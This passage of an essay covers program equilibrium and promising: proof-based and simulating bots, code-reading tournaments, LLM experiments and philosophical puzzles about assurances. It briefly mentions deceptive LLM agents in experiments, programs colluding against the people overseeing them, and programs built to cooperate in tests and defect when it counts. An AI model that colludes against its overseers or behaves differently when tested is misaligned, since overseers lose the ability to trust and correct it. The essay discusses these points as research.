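A program could avoid CliqueBot's problem by working out what the other program does, however its author wrote it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", that checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols. It goes through every such proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. DupocBot cooperates if one of them proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

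DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program does too, so no program can exploit it as long as the formal system proves only true statements. It defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no such proof. If *k* is large enough, it does find a proof for a program that always cooperates, and so it cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 rather than 2.

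Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, though this is harder to see. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, which looks like a regress that no finite proof could complete. When Critch and colleagues asked computer science graduate students what would happen, most guessed that the programs would defect, even after a few minutes to think and discuss it.

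The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" be called *P*. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Although we may believe that everything the system proves is true, the system can prove this kind of conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway.

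The argument for cooperation then has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of *P* with at most *k* symbols. DupocBot's search would find it and DupocBot would cooperate, so *P* would be true.
2. Step 1 uses only facts about DupocBot's code, so the formal system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves "if *P* has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then *P*". It doesn't need to know whether there is such a proof.
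3. By a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length, the system also proves *P* itself, and for large *k* it needs no more than *k* symbols.
4. Each copy finds this proof, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. It uses a sentence *L*, constructed to mean "if *L* is provable, then *P*". (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose *L* is provable. The system can then check the proof, so it can also prove that *L* is provable. Together with *L*, this gives *P*, so *P* is provable. By the condition of the theorem, *P* is then true. This shows that if *L* is provable, then *P*, which is what *L* means, so we have proved *L*. *L* is therefore provable, and so *P* is true. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves *P* without needing an endless series of proofs about proofs.

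When proofs have a maximum length, checking a proof must not take too many symbols either. Critch and colleagues assumed that the number of symbols needed grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit for a specific formal system and showed that it is enough. They checked the result in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematical proofs. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines, but Lean checks every theorem, so the validity of the proofs doesn't depend on who wrote them.

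Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium. A player who switches to another program gets at most 2 if that program cooperates, and at most 1 if it defects, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose code is very different from its own.

Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Yet for large *k*, two CupodBots defect against each other. If there were a short proof that they defect, they would find it and defect, so Löb's theorem applies.

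When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues had left this case open, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

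DupocBot detects every program that defects against it, but it doesn't recognize every program that cooperates. It can miss a program that cooperates only because that program's own search for a proof has failed. To recognize such a program, DupocBot would have to prove that no short proof of a certain statement exists, which may take more than *k* symbols. In a preprint, Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results for a library of eight programs, including DupocBot itself. Six of them cooperate with DupocBot, and it cooperates with three of those six. For two of the other three, the result depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and the preprint's main analysis assumes that the proof DupocBot needs is too long.

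DupocBot has finitely many proofs to search, but far too many for any computer, so Duclaux and colleagues had to reason about what it would do instead of running it. Some programs are also harder to prove things about than others, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will output. More fundamentally, no general procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, an unreviewed technical report.

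### Running the other program

A simpler way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But if each program begins by running the other, neither finishes. Oesterheld avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it gives its own code to the opponent's program, runs that program, and copies the resulting move. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot.

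Suppose both players submit this program. Ana's program either cooperates outright or runs Ben's, which either cooperates outright or runs Ana's again, and so on. Let *N* be the expected number of programs in this chain, including the first. The first program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same expected length. So

*N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/ε.

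If ε is 0.05, the chain has 20 programs on average. It is certain to end, and the last program cooperates outright. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, so Ana's program cooperates. Ben's cooperates for the same reason.

Now suppose Ben submits a program that always defects. With probability ε, Ana's program cooperates outright and Ben gets 3. Otherwise it runs his program, which defects, so hers defects too and he gets 1. His average is 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε. He would have got 2 by cooperating, so he gains nothing by defecting as long as 1 + 2ε ≤ 2, which means ε is at most 1/2.

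Defecting occasionally doesn't help Ben when ε is less than 1/2. If his program cooperates with probability *p*, independently each time it runs, he averages 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, which is highest when he always cooperates. When ε is exactly 1/2, he averages 2 whatever *p* is.

The limit on ε follows from the accuracy condition for conditional cooperators. The simulating program cooperates with every program that reliably cooperates with it, so *a* is 1, and it defects against a defector with probability 1 − ε, so *d* is 1 − ε. Defecting is no better than cooperating only if *a* + *d* is at least 1.5, so ε can be at most 0.5. Lowering ε reduces what a defector gets but lengthens the chain of simulations. If ε is 0.1, the chain averages 10 programs and a defector gets 1.2. If ε is 0.01, the chain averages 100 programs and a defector gets 1.02.

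Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later round. He shows that one can also turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for one-shot games, and that these programs keep many of the strategies' properties.

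Cooper and colleagues point out that a program that simulates its opponents treats two programs the same if they always make the same moves, even if their code is written differently. It can also deal with an opponent too complicated to prove anything about, provided it has the opponent's code and enough time to run it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another. They suggest that being able to simulate AI agents could make it easier to trust and cooperate with them.

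The method can fail with three players. Each program would then have two others to run, and would run each with probability 1 − ε, so every run would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the expected number of runs grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues developed other simulating programs that reach a much wider range of equilibria, and proved a folk theorem for the case where all the programs share a source of random numbers. Without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

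### Tournaments and experiments

In 2013, users of the forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 21 entries, in which each program received its opponent's code. The organiser's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran the opponent against one particular program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent cooperated in that test. A rival program can easily exploit this entry by cooperating with that particular program and defecting against everything else.

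The top three finishers in the tournament ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, an unreviewed preprint by a single author, attributes this to the other entrants' poor attempts at analysing code. That seems plausible, and by the accuracy condition, cooperating with opponents who can't make sense of your code gains you little. The players also hadn't agreed on a program in advance, so CliqueBot wouldn't have helped them.

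Language models can also read programs, without relying on exact matching or proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (NeurIPS 2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve models on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to read a strategy's code and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, a change that would defeat CliqueBot, o4-mini was still right 84.2 per cent of the time.

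Most of the other models did much better when they reasoned step by step before answering. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. The models were less accurate about strategies that involved chance.

These scores can't be compared directly with the accuracy that cooperation requires, because they don't separate the recognition rate from the detection rate. The models also had an easier task than DupocBot. Their opponent always cooperated, so they never had to predict how a program would respond to a reader whose own move depended on the prediction.

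Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. In each of ten "meta-rounds", both agents in a pair wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the new programs then played ten rounds of a game. The game was either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collected coins on a grid and lost points when the other player took a coin of their colour.

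All three types of agent generally did best against the agents told to be cooperative. The payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited these only moderately. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its initial mix of types.

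Reading code may not explain much of the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs like tit for tat, which respond to the other player's earlier moves. With ten rounds to play, each program could reward and punish the other without reading its code. The agents did keep adapting to their opponents' previous programs. Another language model classified the strategies, and it judged that a program showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9 per cent of cases after the first meta-round. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the agents would have cooperated in a one-shot game.

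Glass tested one-shot encounters, using strategies written in plain language instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player, the recipient, or keeps them all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Glass wrote up nine strategies and had each play dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself, which made 81 decisions.

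| Strategy | When it shares | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | the recipient is cooperative, but not unconditionally | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | the recipient reciprocates cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
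| Anti-exploiter | the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The counts include each strategy's encounter with its own copy. All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Selfish did worst because only Generous shared with it. The decisions hardly depended on which model read the strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same decision as GPT-5.6 Sol in 79 of the 81 cases, and the same decision as Claude Fable 5 in 78.

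Two conditional strategies that both aim to support cooperation can fail to cooperate with each other because they disagree about how to treat a third. Cooperation coalition takes everything from Generous, because a player who shares with everyone also rewards defectors. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in turn.

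Three features of the design favoured cooperation. Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. On his scale, the dictator loses about 0.68 by sharing and the recipient gains about 3.43. Adding together each pair's two encounters gives payoffs in the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a conditional cooperator's gap only has to exceed 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the parcels. Players also couldn't lie about their strategies, because the text that the others read also determined what each player did.

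The third feature appears when Mirror meets its copy. Each shares if the other would share with it, so both sharing and both taking are equally consistent with the rule. DupocBot escapes a similar circle through Löb's theorem, and the simulating program does so by occasionally cooperating unconditionally. In Glass's tournament, Mirror's rule didn't determine the outcome, and the language model acting as judge chose sharing. Glass acknowledges that this result came from the judge rather than the strategy.

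### When programs know only part of each other's code

Outside a tournament, one side rarely sees all of the other's code. A company may be able to query another company's AI system but not inspect its internal workings, or may know only who developed it. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code, such as 0.7 for DupocBot and 0.3 for a program that always defects.

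It then considers each possible opponent, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, its level of caution. With the probabilities above, a version of DupocBot would cooperate if α were 0.6 and defect if it were 0.8. Partial knowledge also makes DupocBot exploitable, because it may cooperate when the actual opponent is the defector.

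Under full transparency, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the library of eight programs has three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, both always defect and get 0. In the third, players choose at random among three programs, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each averages 1.5. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Each player submits it at least one time in nine in those equilibria.

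To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated populations that started with random mixtures of the eight programs. Programs that earned more than average became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived alone in some, but in most it coexisted with a program that always cooperates and a version of tit for tat.

They then varied transparency from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told which of the eight programs it faces. Values in between give the share of the uncertainty that the information removes. The information came from either "behavioural" signals, which tend to mix up programs that make the same moves against most opponents, or "syntactic" signals, which tend to mix up programs with similar code. They tested transparency in steps of 0.01 and nine levels of caution from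 0 to 1.

At each level of caution, there was a sharp transparency threshold for full cooperation. Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it, where there was no fully cooperative equilibrium. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, for example, all the equilibria at a transparency of 0.47 were mutual defection, but at 0.48 every population reached full cooperation. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. At a caution level of 1, where programs cooperate only if they are certain, full cooperation required full transparency.

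The exceptions were three narrow ranges of low transparency, in which populations given behavioural signals cycled, with some cooperation but no stable outcome. The single threshold also depends on the earlier assumption about long proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but cooperation didn't begin at one clear point. The same mutual knowledge can also help programs collude against third parties, such as the people meant to oversee them.

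The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for real systems. With these payoffs, a conditional cooperator's gap has to exceed only one third, which is less than in the parcels example. More importantly, players could choose only from the eight programs in the library. Nobody could write a new defector that looked like DupocBot, so even a glimpse of the code could be good evidence of how a program would behave. In an open contest, people would have a strong incentive to write such a defector.

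Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program doesn't avoid this problem if its author can tell the test encounters from the real one, because he can write it to cooperate in the tests and defect in the real one. The sample entry in the 2013 tournament had this weakness, since everyone knew which program it would use as its test.

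## How a promise lets others count on a later choice

Programs that read each other's code move at the same time, and neither author can back out after submitting. In ordinary agreements, one side usually performs first, and the other performs later, when it already has what it wanted. If Ana hands Ben $200 on Monday and he does his part on Friday, she has to foresee on Monday what he will do once he no longer needs anything from her.

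### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a large reward for taking him home. He can't pay her now, so he promises to pay when they arrive.

He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him because he will already have had the ride, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him there for the night.

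If the reward is $1,000 and the trip costs the driver $200 in time and fuel, she should drive him whenever her credence that he will pay exceeds 0.2, whether or not she likes him or thinks he is generally honest. His promise helps only if it raises that credence, and saying "I'll pay you" doesn't raise it when his face shows that he won't.

Parfit replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do, so the traveller can't decide to pay if he knows he won't, even though deciding would get him home. If he can decide to pay, he must already believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests.

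Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the story, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* discusses, raises the stakes. The traveller is dying of thirst, the driver is an expert at reading faces, and she wants $1,000 when they reach town. The expert needn't be perfect. Suppose she rescues only people she expects to pay, with recognition rate *a* and detection rate *d*. If being rescued is worth *V* and the fare is *c*, then:

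- someone who would pay expects *a*(*V* − *c*);
- someone who wouldn't pay expects (1 − *d*)*V*.

A traveller does better as someone who would pay when *a* + *d* − 1 > *ac*/*V*. If he values his life at $1,000,000, the right-hand side is at most 0.001. Honesty would then be worthwhile even with a driver who judged people as poorly as the *Golden Balls* viewers, with rates of 0.60 and 0.46. A traveller who would pay would expect $599,400, compared with $540,000 for one who wouldn't. In Parfit's milder case, avoiding a night in the desert might be worth only $3,000. With the same fare and driver, the honest traveller would expect $1,200 and the dishonest one $1,620.

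The traveller won't get home if he follows either of the two decision theories from Newcomb's problem. Once in town, a causal decision theorist reasons that paying can't affect whether he was rescued. An evidential decision theorist already knows he was rescued, so refusing to pay gives him no bad news about it. Both foresee in the desert that they will refuse. Because the traveller knows he has been rescued when he decides whether to pay, the AI Alignment Forum compares the case to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Functional decision theory evaluates a whole way of deciding, including its effect on anyone who predicts it, and its supporters hold that the traveller should pay even after he arrives.

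### The toxin puzzle

The driver wants her money, but in Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) nobody cares whether the later act takes place. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. You are free to change your mind after that.

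If you plan tonight to drop the intention in the morning, you don't intend to drink the toxin. The contract forbids you to give yourself a new reason to drink it, such as by arranging for a hitman to kill you, or for your fortune to go to a political party you oppose, if you don't. It also rules out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. You have to intend to drink the toxin while knowing that by the afternoon you will have every reason to pour it away.

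Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under our control. He thought an intention was a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act itself. If it were a command you give yourself, you could give it at midnight and collect the money. But the money is only a reason to intend to drink the toxin, and you have no reason to drink it. We can't intend something just because intending it would be useful, and the same is true of belief.

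A less accurate scanner wouldn't remove the difficulty. Wapner (2024) considers a fallible lie detector and cites estimates that current methods correctly classify 70 to 80 per cent of both truths and lies, though he warns that their accuracy is hard to establish. At 75 per cent accuracy, you would expect $750,000 and a day's illness if you sincerely intended to drink, and $250,000 if you falsely claimed to intend it. You would still have a large incentive to intend to drink, but no reason to drink.

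*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers think an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. It names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters.

### Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is selling his farm and retiring to Florida right after the harvest, so he has no reputation to protect. Once he has been helped, he won't return the help if he considers only what will be best for him from then on. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone.

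Gauthier's diagnosis is that the farmer has misunderstood what his reasons are. His aim is for his life to go as well as possible, and always choosing the act with the best future consequences defeats that aim. He should compare whole courses of action. For the traveller dying in the desert, these are:

| Course of action | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|
| Sincerely assure the driver, ride, and pay | $999,000 |
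| Sincerely assure her, ride, then refuse to pay | $1,000,000 |
| Give no assurance | $0 |

The second course is possible, because people do change their minds. But nobody can *choose* it as a whole, since a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it. This leaves the first and the third. By Gauthier's test, keeping an assurance is rational if, when the time comes, you expect keeping it to leave you better off than if you had never given one. The traveller should therefore pay. Because he knows that paying will be rational, he can sincerely tell the driver that he will.

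The test allows people to break foolish assurances. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping the promise would leave you worse off than if you had never made it, so on Gauthier's account it is rational to break it. But if you offer $100 for something that is worth $100 to you, and then realise that the owner would have taken $50, you should still pay the $100, because you are no worse off than if you had made no offer. If you reneged whenever you regretted a price, sellers who knew this about you would refuse to deal with you.

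In the toxin puzzle, Gauthier thinks you should drink. He imagines that you could convince the billionaire by being tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth a miserable night and a day's illness. So surely, he argues, it is rational just to make up your mind to drink, which has the same benefit and spares you the night on the couch.

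Threats fail the test. Suppose a woman threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin if her neighbour stops helping to maintain it, and he stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave her with a ruined lane, whereas if she had never made it, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. She therefore has no reason to carry it out, and if he knows this, he won't take it seriously. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence as rational, and admitted that this result was somewhat embarrassing.

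Someone who applies Gauthier's test is less predictable than he may seem. Suppose the traveller learns in town that a police patrol would have found him ten minutes later and driven him home for free. Paying now would leave him worse off than if he had made no promise in the desert, so he may refuse. A driver who knows he reasons this way has to judge whether he is sincere and also predict what he will find out later. Gauthier expected his account to need further refinement, and thought that general policies might deal with unexpected costs.

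### Whether a useful disposition makes each act rational

Parfit agrees that it would be rational for the traveller to become trustworthy, but denies that paying would then be rational for someone whose only rational aim is his own good. His example is a man whose children a robber threatens to shoot one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects to be killed whether or not he opens it. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, then begs the robber to go ahead. Threats and torture can no longer influence him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and taking an antidote while the robber was still there would have been irrational. Yet what the man does under the drug's influence is itself irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

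If he is right, showing that the traveller benefits from being disposed to pay doesn't establish a reason to pay in town. Levy makes a similar objection to Gauthier's answer to Kavka in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, arguing that even if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it doesn't follow that drinking it is rational.

Against this kind of objection, Gauthier argues that people who deliberate correctly by his opponent's standard achieve their aims less well than people who don't, as the opponent has to admit. He sees no reason to accept such a standard when another is available. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the opportunities it opens up, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. Parfit doesn't think this admission is embarrassing. He argues that a theory on which each person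 should make his life go as well as possible already implies that he should become trustworthy if that would be better for him, so the theory doesn't fail in its own terms.

The robbery case refutes the general principle that acts are rational whenever they come from a disposition worth having. It is weaker evidence against Gauthier's claim about assurances, because the drugged man can't respond to reasons, while the traveller in town knows what he is doing and why he agreed to it.

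The dispute over whether paying is rational doesn't matter to the driver as long as the traveller pays, but it affects whether the traveller can promise sincerely. If he believes that paying would be irrational and that he will be rational, he expects not to pay. He then needs a motive other than self-interest, such as the guilt that Robert Frank thought made honest people recognizable. If he accepts Gauthier's view that paying is rational, reasoning alone can lead him to pay.

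In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1998) argues that we need plans because we don't have time to reconsider everything and can coordinate with others only if we can predict our own actions. He thinks this favours sticking to plans, but not to all of them. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects "resolution" because he thinks it leaves people unable to change their choices when they come to rank their options differently, and "sophistication" because it can't explain why people should sometimes keep an intention that conflicts with their present ranking.

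Bratman instead asks whether you would later regret having abandoned the plan. Someone who pours the toxin away, with a million dollars in the bank, won't regret it that evening. So he has no reason to drink it, and if he foresees this, he can't intend to. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this solution particularly compelling. But it doesn't help the selfish traveller, because he won't regret keeping his $1,000 either. A traveller who would be ashamed to have cheated his rescuer is in a better position, because he would regret not paying.

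### How a promise changes what others can foresee

Most people are less transparent and less selfish than Parfit's traveller, and their promises can give others more reason to rely on them. When Ben promises to repay Ana, he tells her something about his plans. He also gives himself more reason to repay her, because if he kept the money, he would feel guilty and she could tell their colleagues that he broke his word. On Friday, she can also remind him of his promise.

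A promise to do something is good evidence only if people who make the promise are more likely to do it than people who don't. That was true of voluntary promises on the Dutch game show, but on *Golden Balls* nearly everybody promised to split, so an opponent learned very little from the promise.

Philosophers disagree about why a promise gives Ana a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) recounts that Hume found it mysterious that uttering a form of words could create an obligation, and compared it to transubstantiation. He thought promises could exist only where people had already developed a convention of making and keeping them. On his account, each person sees that everyone benefits from the convention and that everyone else sees this too, so he keeps his agreements, expecting others to keep theirs. People first keep promises out of self-interest, and later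 develop a moral sentiment in favour of keeping them. The farmer who is leaving for Florida no longer has the self-interested motive, so his neighbour has to hope that he has developed the moral sentiment.

John Rawls argued that the convention also explains why breaking a promise is wrong. Someone who benefits from a fair practice of promising and then breaks his word is a free rider. Thomas Scanlon objected that this account identifies the wrong victim. If Ben keeps the money, he primarily wrongs Ana, not everybody who makes promises.

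Scanlon's own theory is about the expectations that a promise creates. Suppose Ben deliberately leads Ana to expect repayment, knowing that she wants to be sure of it. He aims to make her sure, has good reason to think he has succeeded, and both of them understand all this. Then he must repay her unless she releases him or he has some special justification. This duty doesn't depend on any convention. If Ben doesn't pay, he wrongs Ana even if she never made plans that depended on the money. Judith Jarvis Thomson, by contrast, holds that a promise invites someone to plan around it, and that breaking it wrongs them only if they did so and lose something as a result.

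Critics object that expectation theories are circular. Ana's best reason to expect repayment is that Ben is now obliged to repay and takes his obligations seriously. But if he is obliged only because she expects repayment, she can't use the obligation as her reason for expecting it. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace suggest that a convention could avoid this circularity. Ana expects repayment because people generally keep promises, and her expectation then explains why Ben would wrong her in particular if he didn't repay. Another of Scanlon's own cases, the "profligate pal", is harder for his theory to explain. The pal has broken so many promises that his friend no longer believes him. When he promises again to repay a loan, he creates no expectation, but most people think he ought to repay it.

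In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman thinks a promise is more like an invitation to rely on someone than like evidence. Ana could rely on Ben because of his ten-year record, as she might rely on dark clouds to bring rain. When he promises, he takes responsibility for her relying on him, and she can treat his word as a reason to spend Saturday's rent money today. She doesn't need to collect evidence that he is reliable, as long as she would stop trusting him if she found evidence that he wasn't.

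This explains how someone can honor a promise without doing exactly what he promised. Suppose Ben promised to leave the cash on Ana's desk on Friday, but there have been thefts in the office, so he locks the money in his drawer until he can reach her. Ana doesn't find the money where she expected it, but Ben hasn't betrayed her trust. He would betray it if he paid only because someone forced him to, even though she would get what she expected.

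Hinchman can also explain the case of the profligate pal more easily. He holds that a speaker becomes obligated by giving the assurance, whether or not the listener believes him. So the pal is obligated to repay, even though his friend has plenty of evidence against him and shouldn't count on the money. A promise can create an obligation without making the later choice any easier to foresee.

### Could perfect utilitarians promise?

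D. H. Hodgson raised a similar suspicion of circularity in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He argued that act-utilitarians, who always do whatever will have the best consequences for everyone, couldn't make useful promises if they were perfectly rational and knew this about each other.

Suppose Ana and Ben are act-utilitarians, and Ben has promised to meet Ana at the station to move some furniture for a charity. If both turn up, they will do 10 units of good. One person alone can't move anything, and each could do 3 units of good elsewhere. Ben should go only if he thinks Ana is more than 30% likely to be there, and the same is true of her. His promise doesn't change these numbers. It could give him a reason to go only by making Ana expect him, but she knows that he will go only if he has a reason. Each therefore has a reason to go only if the other is likely enough to go, and the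 promise doesn't seem to make either of them more likely to.

In *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), David Lewis answered that Hodgson had shown only that rationality and utilitarianism don't produce the expectation by themselves, not that they rule it out. If Ana and Ben know that people in their community keep their word, each has good reason to expect the other at the station. Going is then the best thing for each to do, so the expectation makes itself true. Peter Singer, replying in the same year, thought that act-utilitarians would also see how much good the practice of keeping one's word did, and so would have a utilitarian reason to build it up.

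Lewis's answer seems right for cases like this one. The rule "go if the other will go" is consistent with both going and with neither going, just as the Mirror strategy's rule in Glass's tournament was consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Something else has to determine which outcome occurs, and a known custom of keeping promises can do that.

But Ana and Ben want the same thing, unlike the driver and the traveller. A utilitarian driver would have rescued the traveller without being promised anything. Lewis's answer helps less when keeping a promise will do no good by the time it falls due. Suppose a dying woman asks Ben to spend her savings on a grand tombstone, and he agrees in private. After her death, nobody will be disappointed if he gives the money to a hospital, so an act-utilitarian will do that. If she knows him well enough to foresee this, his promise can't comfort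 her.

### Promising against the evidence

People who marry often promise to stay together for life, and many of them know that a large share of marriages end in divorce. If a sincere promise requires believing that you will keep it, as Gauthier says of assurances, then a couple who know this seem to be either insincere, because they don't believe what they promise, or irrational, because they believe it against the evidence.

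One response is that a promise should match the promiser's own best prediction. On this view, a man who thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of leaving should promise only to try to stay, or should mention the 40 per cent. The other person will plan her life around what he says, so he should not give her more confidence than he has himself.

Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that when something is up to you, you may settle what you will do by considering your reasons for doing it, and believe on that basis that you will. A couple should go by the forecast on whether it will rain on their wedding day, because the weather isn't up to them, but whether they stay together is at least partly up to them. On his view, a man who predicts his own fidelity from statistics is looking at himself as though he were somebody else. So someone with good enough reasons to keep a difficult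 promise can make it sincerely and rationally, even though the evidence suggests that he may well fail.

This account fits an immediate decision better than a marriage. A man can settle whether to take a cigarette now by deciding, but when he promises to still be married in forty years, he can't settle today what he will decide then, and the outcome also depends on his wife. His past failures may also be evidence that, when the time comes, he gives too little weight to the reasons that persuade him now.

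Even if Marušić is right about what the promiser may believe, the listener isn't the one who will make the choice. If she has to decide whether to give up her job and move abroad with the promiser, she should surely consider how often people like him have kept such promises. They can avoid deceiving each other if both know the odds and he promises anyway, because he then commits himself to staying without claiming to be more likely to stay than he is.

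### Why people keep their promises

Economists have tested whether people keep promises because others expect them to or because they have given their word. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg introduced the game most widely used for this in 2006. In the version Ismayilov and Potters (2012) ran for *Promises as Commitments*, player A chooses "out", which gives both players €5, or "in". If A chooses "in", player B can either keep €14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which gives B €10 and A a five-in-six chance of €12. A gets €10 on average if B rolls, so she should choose "in" only if she thinks B is more than 50% likely to roll.

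Charness and Dufwenberg let B send a written message to A before they played. With messages, the share of B players who rolled rose from under half to about two thirds. They attributed the increase to guilt, arguing that a promise makes A expect more and that B, knowing this, would feel worse about letting A down.

Christoph Vanberg (2008) separated A's expectations from B's own promise by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. A player could then face someone who expected a lot because another player had made her a promise. Ismayilov and Potters report that these higher expectations didn't make people more generous, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. Ismayilov and Potters also describe an experiment without messages by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010), in which learning what A expected didn't affect what B did.

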